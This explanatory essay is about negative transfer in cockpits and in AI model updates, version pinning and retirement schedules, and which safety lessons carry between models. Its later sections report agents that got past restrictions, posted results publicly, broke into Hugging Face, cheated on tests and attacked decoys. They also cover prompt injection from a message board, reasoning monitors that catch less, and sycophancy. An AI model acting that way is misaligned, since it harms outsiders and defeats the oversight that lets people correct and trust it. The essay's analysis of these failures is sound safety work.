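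In the classic experiments, people learned a list of word pairs, answering each prompt with a particular word, and then learned a second list. If the second list had the same prompts but different answers, they learned it more slowly than people whose first list had been unrelated, and they kept giving the old answers by mistake. New prompts caused little interference. In 1949 the psychologist Charles Osgood combined such results into a general rule that experience of one situation helps in another that needs the same response and hurts in one that needs the opposite response, with both effects growing as the situations become more alike.

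A system that looks nothing like the old one is therefore unlikely to cause much negative transfer, though its users also lose the benefit of their experience. The worst case is a system that looks the same but behaves differently, such as a chat window whose developer has replaced the model behind it. Experiments with word lists probably exaggerate the problem, because most of what people carry over from an old system helps them in practical skills. Interference also tends to fade with practice, though pilots in an emergency don't have time to practice.

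### The wrong engine at Kegworth

On 8 January 1989 a British Midland 737-400 was climbing out of London towards Belfast when a fan blade broke in its left engine. The aircraft shuddered and the cockpit smelled of burning. The pilots throttled back and then shut down the right engine, which was working normally. The left engine kept running until the aircraft was 2.4 nautical miles from the runway at East Midlands Airport, then lost power. The aircraft crashed into a motorway embankment near Kegworth, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

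In *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*, the British investigator, Trimble (1990), writes that the captain said he had thought the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin, which got most of its air from the right engine. Trimble writes that this reasoning might have suited "other aircraft he had flown", but that some of the cabin air in a 737-400 comes from the left engine. Trimble does not specify earlier 737s, although a common explanation is that the captain's knowledge of them misled him about which engine supplied the cabin with air.

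Trimble also doubts that this reasoning mattered much, because the captain gave the order to throttle back only 19 seconds after the shaking began. The captain more likely relied on the first officer, who, when asked which engine was faulty, began to say "left" and then said "right".

The vibration gauges are a better example of negative transfer. The left engine's gauge reached its maximum within two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes, but neither pilot remembered seeing it. The captain rarely looked at these gauges because he thought they were unreliable, a view he had probably formed while flying the DC-9. Older gauges had picked up shaking from other sources, such as rough runways, and operators had removed them from several types, including the DC-9. The 737-400's gauges filtered out this shaking and were much more reliable, but nobody had told the captain this during his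 737 training.

However, the first officer had never flown another type of jet, so he had no old distrust of the gauge, and he missed it too. Part of the reason may have been a new electronic display, which replaced long mechanical pointers with short lit ones. Trimble's team surveyed 120 pilots who had used the display, and fewer than 10% reported any difficulty converting to it. But 64% of those at British Midland and 39% of those at other airlines said it did not draw attention effectively to rapid changes. Trimble suggests that new instruments may differ more from old ones when something is wrong than when everything is normal. If so, pilots can feel comfortable with a display before they have seen it show a failure.

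The captain had flown the 737-400 for 23 hours and the first officer for 53. They had taken a one-day course on how it differed from the 737-300, but British Midland had no simulator with the new display. In the simulators they did use, nearly every engine problem ended with a shutdown, so the pilots may have been repeating what they had practised. The shuddering stopped just as they throttled back the right engine, which convinced them they had chosen correctly. Trimble concluded that they had disconnected the automatic throttle at a moment that happened to let the damaged engine recover.

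Trimble attributes the wrong diagnosis mainly to haste, so negative transfer was at most one of several causes.

### Two descent modes at Strasbourg

The crew of the A320 that hit a mountain near Strasbourg in January 1992 set their descent with a knob that had two modes. One mode set the angle of descent in degrees, and the other set the vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute. A button switched between them, and the same window showed either value. A descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and one of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", according to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*.

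The captain had planned a 3.3-degree approach, a descent of about 800 feet per minute. The aircraft instead descended at about 3,300 feet per minute and hit the mountain some 45 seconds later. In its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the French Commission of Investigation examined possible causes ranging from instrument faults to pilot errors. It judged a mix-up over the descent mode quite probable and a fault in the control unit very improbable, but could not prove either. The two pilots had also communicated poorly, and the aircraft had no system to warn them of high ground.

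This accident is weak evidence of a habit carried over from an earlier aircraft, but it shows that the same kind of confusion can arise within one cockpit, where the same knob and nearly the same number had two very different meanings.

In its chapter on cockpit design, *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the Commission asked for displays that pilots could not misread. It did not rely on better training alone because distractions could weaken even a well-trained crew's checks. Later A320s showed the same vertical speed as "-3300", which is much harder to mistake for an angle.

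### A pilot's first hours on a new type

Both Strasbourg pilots were experienced, but not on the A320. The captain had 8,806 flying hours, including 162 on the type, and the co-pilot had 3,615, including 61 on the type. Their airline, Air Inter, had been flying A320s for three and a half years. An airline can be well past its early period with a type while some of its pilots are still new to it.

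In the closing section of its report, the Commission said the pilots' inexperience on the A320 was probably linked to their failure to notice the steep descent. Citing accident statistics and ergonomic studies, it added that pilots need about a year of active flying to fully understand a new-generation aircraft.

The pilots' hours alone can't show how much inexperience raised the risk. If pilots fly 600 hours a year and stay on a type for six years, they spend 4.5% of their time in their first 162 hours, and random pairing would put two such pilots together on only 0.2% of flights. At that rate, a crash with such a crew would be a striking coincidence if inexperience made no difference. Such pairs were probably much more common at Air Inter, which must have had many new A320 pilots because 18 of the 29 A320s it had received by February 1992 had arrived since October 1990. A proper estimate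 would need the experience of crews on flights that landed safely.

In April 1992, Air Inter stopped pairing two novices on the A320. It counted pilots as novices until they had 300 hours on the type, or 500 if they came to it with fewer than 1,000 flying hours in total. US rules introduced in 1995 generally require at least one of the two pilots to have 75 hours of airline flying on the type. Such rules can't do much when an airline first introduces a type, because all its pilots are new to it. A company that moves all its staff to a new AI model on the same day has the same problem, because nobody can ask a colleague who already knows how the model fails.

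Pilots who move between related aircraft take differences training, which covers only what has changed. The FAA grades it from A, which can be as little as reading a bulletin, to E, which means qualifying on a new type. The short computer course for pilots moving from the 737NG to the MAX was level B. This kind of training can't prepare pilots for a difference that nobody has identified as important.

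Both accident inquiries called for more practice. Trimble recommended that pilots new to electronic displays first use them in a simulator, where they could see a full range of failures. The Commission said preparatory courses should focus on practical operation, and Air Inter made its course less academic in 1993.

### An AI adviser that changed halfway through

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested what happens when an AI adviser changes after people have learned when to trust it. They hired people online to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Players could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed and earn nothing.

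Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. Players who always accepted its answers would earn nothing on average, because 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. To make money, players had to learn where it failed, for example on all blue squares. The objects' true labels were random, so players could not learn to do the task themselves.

At round 75 of 150, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% for three groups, while a comparison group kept the old version. For one group, Marvin's mistakes followed the same rule as before. For another, the update introduced no new errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For the third, Marvin began to fail on objects it had labelled correctly before. These players did worse than those who had no update, even though Marvin was now more accurate, because they had to relearn when to trust it. Players did better after an update that introduced no new errors.

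The game's payoffs show how this can happen. The table gives average earnings in cents per object under simplified assumptions, not the experiment's results. The second row is an extreme case in which all the new Marvin's errors fall on objects the player had learned to trust Marvin with.

| Player | Before the update | After, with old habits | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows Marvin's errors; update adds none | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
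| Knows Marvin's errors; update moves them all | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| Always accepts | 0 | 1.0 | – |

In the second row, the player still accepts the same 80% of answers, but 15% of all answers are now both wrong and accepted. The player therefore earns an average of 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per round. Each round played with the old habits earns 3 cents less than it would have with no update, and each round after relearning earns only 0.2 cents more. A player who took five rounds to adjust would need another 75 to make up the loss, but only 70 would remain.

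Bansal and colleagues measure an update with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

This score equals one minus the negative flip rate if that rate is measured as a share of the old version's correct answers, as in the previous section, rather than of all cases. In the second row the score is 65/80, or 81%, so an update that preserves most of the old model's correct answers can still eliminate nearly all of an experienced player's earnings for a while.

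Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility for an individual user, which counts only the cases where that user trusts the model. New errors do no harm in work that someone always checks, so the same update could be harmless for an accountant who checks everything but cause problems for a colleague who had reasonably learned to stop checking routine invoices.

Players in this game had unusually favourable conditions for relearning. Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, and players found out after every round whether they had chosen well. People who use chatbots at work often learn of a mistake much later, if at all, so old habits could cause harm for longer. But a chatbot's errors are harder to predict, so many users may never have learned exactly when to trust the old model, and replacing it would make less of their knowledge outdated.

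### Whether trust adjusts after an update

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), a paper on updates that users can't see into, draws on earlier findings to describe the same pattern, in which people's performance falls substantially after a model is updated, then returns to its previous level as they learn how the new version behaves. If it only returns to that level, they have had to relearn the system without yet benefiting from a better model.

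Users may also not realise they need to relearn anything. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept trusting an AI system after an update made it worse. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which reanalyses an earlier experiment, notes that users can carry high expectations from one task to the next, even when the tasks differ substantially. That finding concerns a new task rather than a new model, but users seem likely to carry expectations over to a new model too, especially in a familiar chat window.

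An update that made people reconsider their habits would help those with bad habits. In the table, the player who always accepts benefits from a more accurate Marvin wherever its errors fall, because that player never learned where the old errors were. Someone who trusts a model too much also has little useful knowledge to lose, and a visible change might prompt them to start checking. Others make the opposite mistake and avoid giving a new model a task because an older one was bad at it, much as the captain at Kegworth ignored a gauge that had become reliable.

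But a complete reset would also remove habits that still work. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested an AI assistant that instead adapted its behaviour to how much each user trusted it. Under-reliance fell when users' trust was low, over-reliance fell when it was high, and users' decisions became more accurate. However, the assistant received each user's trust level after every interaction, and simple ways of estimating trust from past interactions worked poorly. The experiment also did not involve updating the model.

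Little direct evidence shows that release notes or warnings prevent errors after a new model arrives. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites work by Pareek and colleagues in which just telling users that a model had been updated could help restore their trust after failures. That is useful if the update fixed the failures, but otherwise the notice could make people trust the model too much. To learn whether notices prevent errors, researchers would need to compare how often users accept wrong answers and reject right ones with and without a notice.

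British Midland's experience suggests that written notices may not be enough. In March 1988, ten months before the Kegworth crash, Boeing issued a bulletin telling crews what to do when the engine vibration gauge read above 4 out of 5. British Midland gave a copy to all its 737 pilots and added the procedure to their quick-reference handbook. Both pilots should have known about it, according to Trimble, but neither noticed the gauge at its maximum. They had never practised an emergency that required using the gauge.

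## Fixed model versions and retirement schedules

A business that doesn't want its staff to relearn a model every few weeks can keep using the old one for a while through version pinning. Its software specifies a model in each request to the developer's service, and if it specifies a snapshot, the same weights should process the request every time. For example, a request for gpt-5-2025-08-07 goes to the GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025, even after newer models come out.

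When software requests a model by a name that always points to the newest version, the model's developer decides when the model changes. Google pointed gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Software using that name therefore ran for four months on a model that Google still classed as a preview. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before each switch and advises most businesses to name a specific stable model instead.

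Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lets customers choose how their model version is updated. They can switch automatically to each new default version when it appears, switch automatically only when their current version expires, or never switch automatically. Customers who choose the last option have to switch by hand before their version expires, or their software stops working.

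### What happens on the shutdown date

At OpenAI and Anthropic, requests to a retired model fail. Microsoft switches customers to a new model unless they have turned off automatic upgrades, in which case their requests return the error "410 Gone". On 31 March 2026 it moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o snapshots to GPT-5.1. Microsoft had not previously offered GPT-5.1 as a standard deployment, so customers who wanted to test it first had to use another kind.

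Google sometimes redirects requests even when they name a specific model. On 8 October 2026, Google announced in its changelog that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had been generally available for eight weeks, would now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers who had followed Google's advice to name a stable model therefore got a different one.

Customers notice an error at once, but a redirected product keeps running on a model they may never have tested. For a tool that drafts marketing emails, the redirect is probably better than an outage. For one that checks drug doses, an outage may be safer if staff have another way to do the work.

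### How much notice customers get

| Provider | Minimum notice for main models | Minimum notice for previews |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | 60 days | – |
| Google, for developers | "Advance notice" of no stated length | 2 weeks |
| Microsoft | 60 days | 30 days |

OpenAI gives at least three months' notice for specialised variants, such as its programming models, and can shorten any of its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half the usual minimum for generally available models, without explaining why. Microsoft also allows itself emergency retirements but refuses all requests to postpone a retirement. Google's figures come from its model list and its *Gemini deprecations*, which lists the earliest possible shutdown dates.

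Anthropic used to give much more notice before retiring a model. Under the September 2024 version of its *Model Deprecations*, customers got at least six months' notice and a guarantee that a new model would remain available for at least a year. In the current version, *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises 60 days' notice, and each of the last five announcements listed there gave 60 to 62 days.

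Customers can get long notice of a model's retirement but much less time to test its replacement. OpenAI gave notice on 11 June 2026 that GPT-5 would shut down in December, and now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol in its place. Even the earlier GPT-6 Sol came out only in late September, so customers had less than half of the six months to test the recommended replacement. Microsoft names a replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best one by the time customers move.

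The replacement may not last long either. In autumn 2025, Anthropic recommended Claude Opus 4.1 to customers still using Claude 3 Opus. A customer who switched to it on the last possible day, 5 January 2026, had to switch again by 5 August.

Many customers have fine-tuned a model, which means training it further on their own examples. When OpenAI shuts down the original model, it shuts down the fine-tuned versions too. From 6 January 2027, existing customers will also be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs through OpenAI's self-service system, so they can't use it to repeat the work on a newer model. Microsoft plans to keep fine-tuned versions of one GPT-4o snapshot running until October 2027.

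### Service lives

In the table, a model's service life runs from its snapshot date or general release to its retirement. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, it ends at the model's redirection.

| Model | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 snapshot | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 |
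| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | 24 May 2024 | 24 May 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 2 |

The table exaggerates how much service lives have shortened, because a recent model can appear in it only if its life was short. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, is missing because Google still offers it to past users and has set no end date.

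The same model can also have different retirement dates at different companies. Microsoft lists GPT-5 until 6 February 2027, eight weeks after OpenAI shuts it down, but lists the newer GPT-5.2 only until 12 December 2026. Dates have differed even within Google. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer found a retirement date of 20 October 2026 on one of the company's two platforms and no date on the other.

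Airlines have flown the A320 since 1988. If Airbus had withdrawn it after 16 months, the length of GPT-5's service life, the plane would have left service in August 1989, before the crashes at Bangalore and Strasbourg and the changes that followed them. GPT-5 has been used far more in its 16 months than the A320 was in its first 16, but harms that take a year to appear would barely have had time to emerge.

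Still, 16 months is much longer than the typical 67 days between OpenAI's flagship models. In the replacement model used earlier, with fast learning and 80% carry-over, someone who switches every 67 days averages 1.9 accidents per million uses, and someone who switches every 16 months averages 1.1.

That comparison is too favourable to pinning, because it is based on a model in which engineers keep removing faults during a product's service life. Engineers can improve an A320's displays and software without making it a different aircraft type, but nobody can repair a snapshot's weights without creating a different snapshot. A pinned AI model becomes safer only through changes around it, such as better instructions and checks, or as users learn where it fails.

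### What pinning does not freeze

Pinning a model version fixes its weights, but the provider can still change the filters, the hidden instructions in chat apps, and the software and chips that run the model. A stricter filter, for example, can make a pinned model seem to refuse requests it answered the day before.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described in unusual detail three overlapping faults in the systems that ran its models. None of the faults involved a change to the models' weights.

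The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers increased the number sent to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. The system tended to keep sending a user's requests to the same kind of server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

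On 25 August, a configuration error on one type of chip began to give high probabilities to words that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in replies, and others got obvious mistakes in computer code. The same day, Anthropic released new code for choosing each next word. This exposed a hidden fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, and the system could then miss the most likely word.

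Anthropic began to fix the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after it started. Its tests had missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand, and promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service.

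Pinning Claude Sonnet 4's exact snapshot did not protect customers from any of this. A customer who was also testing a new model that month could easily have blamed the model for a server fault. Customers therefore need to keep running regression tests while they use a pinned model, as well as before they switch to a new one.

These problems may become more likely as a model ages. In 2025 Anthropic warned that deprecated models were "likely to be less reliable than active models", although its current rules no longer include this warning. It may have referred to outages rather than wrong answers.

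Businesses that need everything to stay the same can run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on their own computers. As Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* points out, no company can switch such a model off. But the business then has to find and fix faults in the serving software on its own, with far less traffic to reveal them.

### Keeping the old faults

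A pinned model keeps its weaknesses along with the behaviour its users have tested. If attackers find a jailbreak that works on the model, it will keep working until the provider blocks it with a filter or retires the model. Users also miss the new model's gains, which in most updates outnumber the losses.

An older version is sometimes better for a particular job. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers objected to the planned shutdown of a March 2025 model that reads text aloud, because the December snapshot did not follow instructions properly. OpenAI had set the shutdown for 23 July 2026, but now lists 6 January 2027 as the shutdown date for both snapshots. Others in the thread were more upset about losing fine-tuned models they had spent a lot of time on.

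A shutdown date can also make many customers switch at once. Airlines retire an aircraft type gradually over decades, so they never have to retrain all its pilots in the same month. Customers who put off leaving GPT-5 until December 2026 will all be new to its replacement at the same time. Many will probably choose the replacement OpenAI recommends, so a fault in that model could affect all of them. They can avoid this by moving a few tasks well before the deadline and keeping the old model for the rest.

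### GPT-4o in ChatGPT

People who use ChatGPT directly can't pin a snapshot and can only choose from the models OpenAI puts in the menu. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the menu. After many users complained, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these customers had wanted more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's way of talking.

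On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time the company did not bring the model back. OpenAI said business customers could keep using it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. Software developers will have had access for about 11 months longer than ChatGPT users when the last GPT-4o snapshots shut down.

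Tom's Guide reports that by January, only about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This suggests that most people who objected in August needed time rather than permanent access. But the figure understates how many people wanted the model, because only paying users could choose it. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% is hundreds of thousands of people.

These users wanted stability, but not necessarily for safety. VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that GPT-4o's training had made it prone to flattering users and reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign to save it was a sign of the problem. The critic may be wrong about most of the people who missed the model. Still, users can be most attached to behaviour that a developer has good reason to change, so their wish to keep a model is poor evidence that keeping it is safe.

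### Agreed limits for medical software

US rules for medical devices allow a middle course between freezing a model and replacing it freely. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan describing planned changes. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

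In guidance completed in December 2024, the FDA asks for three things in a plan for AI software. The manufacturer has to list the specific changes it intends to make. It has to explain how it will make and check each one, including the data it will use, the tests the new version must pass and how it will release the update. It also has to assess the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

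Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. A plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner and release the new version, but only if it finds at least as many strokes as the old version in a fixed set of test cases and raises no more false alarms. Using the program to look for tumours would need a separate application, because that changes the device's purpose.

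This approach lets engineers correct faults while users keep most of the behaviour they know. It suits small, predictable changes to a model the manufacturer controls. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a device built on GPT-5, because the manufacturer can't predict how OpenAI's next model will behave. The notice periods could also be too short. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers, but Anthropic's minimum notice before retiring a model is 60 days.

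### Whether pinning reduces failures

Direct evidence that pinning reduces failures is hard to find. Measurements of negative flips show that switching models breaks some tasks that used to work, so pinning should prevent those failures until the customer has to switch. Xu and Wu's maths results suggest that skipping a version can also reduce the total number of losses. But neither finding includes the failures that a newer model would have prevented in the meantime.

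The closest comparison in ordinary software is between Firefox's slow and rapid editions. The slow edition had slightly fewer known vulnerabilities, but Mozilla kept repairing it, and a developer can't repair the weights of a pinned AI model. Comparing customers who pin a model with customers who don't would also be misleading, since those who pin are probably more careful in other ways.

A fair test would randomly split similar requests between a pinned model and the newest one, and count failures by how much harm they did. It would have to run longer than the pinned model's service life, to include the forced move to a newer model. Researchers would also need access to the old model after its retirement, to tell whether a failure came from the new model or from harder requests. Anthropic lists the loss of models for comparative studies as one downside of retiring them. It has committed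 to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but has set no date.

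## Which safety lessons have carried from one AI model to the next

Customers who stay on an old model keep its known faults, and those who switch rely on the developer to have fixed them in the new one. The table shows where a developer can keep the lessons behind those fixes, and whether the lessons carry over when the model is replaced.

| Where the lesson is | What it consists of | What happens when a new model arrives |
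|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The old model no longer makes the mistake | Lost if the developer trains from scratch, partly kept if the new model starts from the old weights |
| Training data | Examples and grading methods that correct the mistake | Survives, but may work less well on the new model |
| Test suites | Past failures to try on every new model | Survive until the developer retires them as too easy |
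| Monitoring | Software that flags the behaviour during use | Survives, but the new model may show fewer of the signs |
| Procedures | Rules on who can stop a test or a launch | Survive if people follow them |
| Staff | Memory of what went wrong and why | Survives while they stay and colleagues consult them |

Results from OpenAI's GPT-6 models suggest that reusing the same types of training data is not enough to carry a safety lesson fully from one model to the next. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released 19 days after GPT-6 Astra, had the same types of data and training as Astra. In one test, models doing a browsing task came across a simulated message board with instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. The older GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in none, and GPT-6 Sol in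 11%.

Written instructions can be reused unchanged with a new model, though it may need them less. In simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol did something harmful, such as making an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of tests. Instructions on when to ask for the user's approval cut this to 8.0%. The same instructions only reduced Astra's rate from 3.4% to 3.0%, apparently because it had already learned most of their content in training. A developer who tested only Astra might drop the instructions as useless and then find that the next model needs them.

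An unchanged monitoring system can become less effective when the model it checks is replaced. Models such as Astra write out their reasoning as they work, and OpenAI uses other models to check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Astra's reasoning generally gave these monitors less evidence than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so the same monitors could catch less after a switch from Sol to Astra.

### Flattery

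In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, but none of its launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update did well in the standard tests and that users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial. One probable cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, which could be dangerous.

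OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, its term for a model's excessive flattery of or agreement with users, and to let such problems block a launch even when the other measurements looked good. Through these tests and procedures, OpenAI could apply the lesson to later models after GPT-4o was replaced.

Those tests were in use by the time GPT-5 came out in August 2025. GPT-5's system card lists sycophancy scores, where lower is better, of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 and 0.040 for its reasoning version. GPT-4o had therefore remained fairly flattering after OpenAI withdrew the update, and the larger improvement came with its replacement. When users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI made it warmer and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Four months earlier, OpenAI could not have checked this and would have had to rely on users' reactions,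 which had just misled it.

Research on a related danger, users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, was not yet part of OpenAI's launch process in May 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI was testing for it in long simulated conversations. It has kept these tests through several generations of models, but not every new model does better on them. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-6 Sol showed no statistically significant change from GPT-5.6 Sol.

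### Invented facts

Models also hallucinate, meaning they state false things as fact. This problem got worse for a time. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 16% for o1, a reasoning model from late 2024. The rate rose to 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini, both released in April 2025.

OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims than o1, so it made more correct ones as well as more false ones. Its accuracy was 59%, up from o1's 47%. If accuracy and the false-answer rate are both shares of all questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more false ones per 100 questions. It was the better model only for people to whom a false answer does less than about 70% as much harm as a correct one does good (12/17), which probably excludes most people looking up facts they can't easily check.

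GPT-5 reversed the trend. OpenAI found that, on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, the share of false claims was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning version than for o3. Part of the change came from declining to answer more often. On a separate set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while a small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined to answer the rest. OpenAI's researchers argued that common tests encourage guessing because they give no credit for saying "I don't know". That lesson is about how to grade models, so it should apply to any later model trained in a similar way.

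OpenAI used factual errors reported by users of earlier models to test a new one, Astra. It took the real conversations in which users had reported the errors and checked whether Astra made any error and whether it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures.

But a test made of old failures favours the new model. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of conversations, independently of each other. If the test contains only the old model's failures, the old model will fail every case and the new one only 10%, although neither is better. Such a test also can't detect negative flips, because it has no cases that the old model got right. The bias is probably smaller here, since some of the complaints may concern models older than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

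### Agents that exceed their authority

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an agent built to work alone for very long periods. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to carry out a task. Staff had told this one to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service, but it spent an hour getting past its restrictions and then published the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

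OpenAI's launch tests had not covered failures of this kind. The company suspended access to the model, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, because each step could seem acceptable alone. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access.

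This is how engineers would like reliability growth to work, with few users, quick detection and a repair before wider release. But other parts of the company lacked this protection. On the day OpenAI published this account, its security staff linked the company's own agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

The agents had been taking tests of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution, and they looked for answers elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of most agents that its staff used for programming, but not of agents in these tests. It estimates that its current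 monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made that estimate knowing what to look for.

Staff had also seen warnings. In late May a team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the managers who handled it did not know how significant the message board was. They repaired the affected service and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI failed to get a warning to the people who needed it, as Babcock & Wilcox did before Three Mile Island, rather than forgetting a lesson it had learned.

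OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Customers already had this protection, which the test environment lacked.

After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training. It now monitors all tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also expanding its use of grading that rewards a model for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

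Test results suggest that some safety lessons carried over from GPT-5.6 Sol to the next model, Astra. OpenAI added a decoy to the hardest hacking tasks, a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol substantially attacked the decoy in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI says it did not create training exercises to match this test. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a warning or refusal in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra.

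The most realistic comparison used 54,218 programming tasks that OpenAI's staff had previously given to its agents. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, Astra, continue each task in a simulation, and counted serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. It found 73 cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra. If the two models were equally prone to such behaviour, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

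On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, another agent exceeded its limits, contacting an outside chatbot during a training run despite restrictions on internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other tool-using work with its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

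GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour suggests that the restraint shown by the earlier Astra did not fully carry over, even within the same company and only weeks later. OpenAI's tests did carry over, and so did its willingness to act on them. It held GPT-6.1 Astra back, whereas in April 2025 it had overruled its testers' doubts. It is also possible that the earlier Astra had the same fault. If OpenAI made its tests stricter after that model, they could have found a problem that the earlier tests missed. Only running both models through the same tests would settle that.

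Launch tests protect customers, but not outsiders harmed by a model that the developer is still training or testing. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release. An airliner that fails its flight tests endangers its test crew and perhaps people on the ground, while an agent in training may be able to reach computers anywhere.

### Conflicting tests of newer models

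Outside tests show less progress. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models cheated in hacking tests by using shortcuts or forbidden actions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.4 rate comes from 475 runs. If the other models had about as many, the differences could be due to chance, and two successive updates made no clear difference to cheating.

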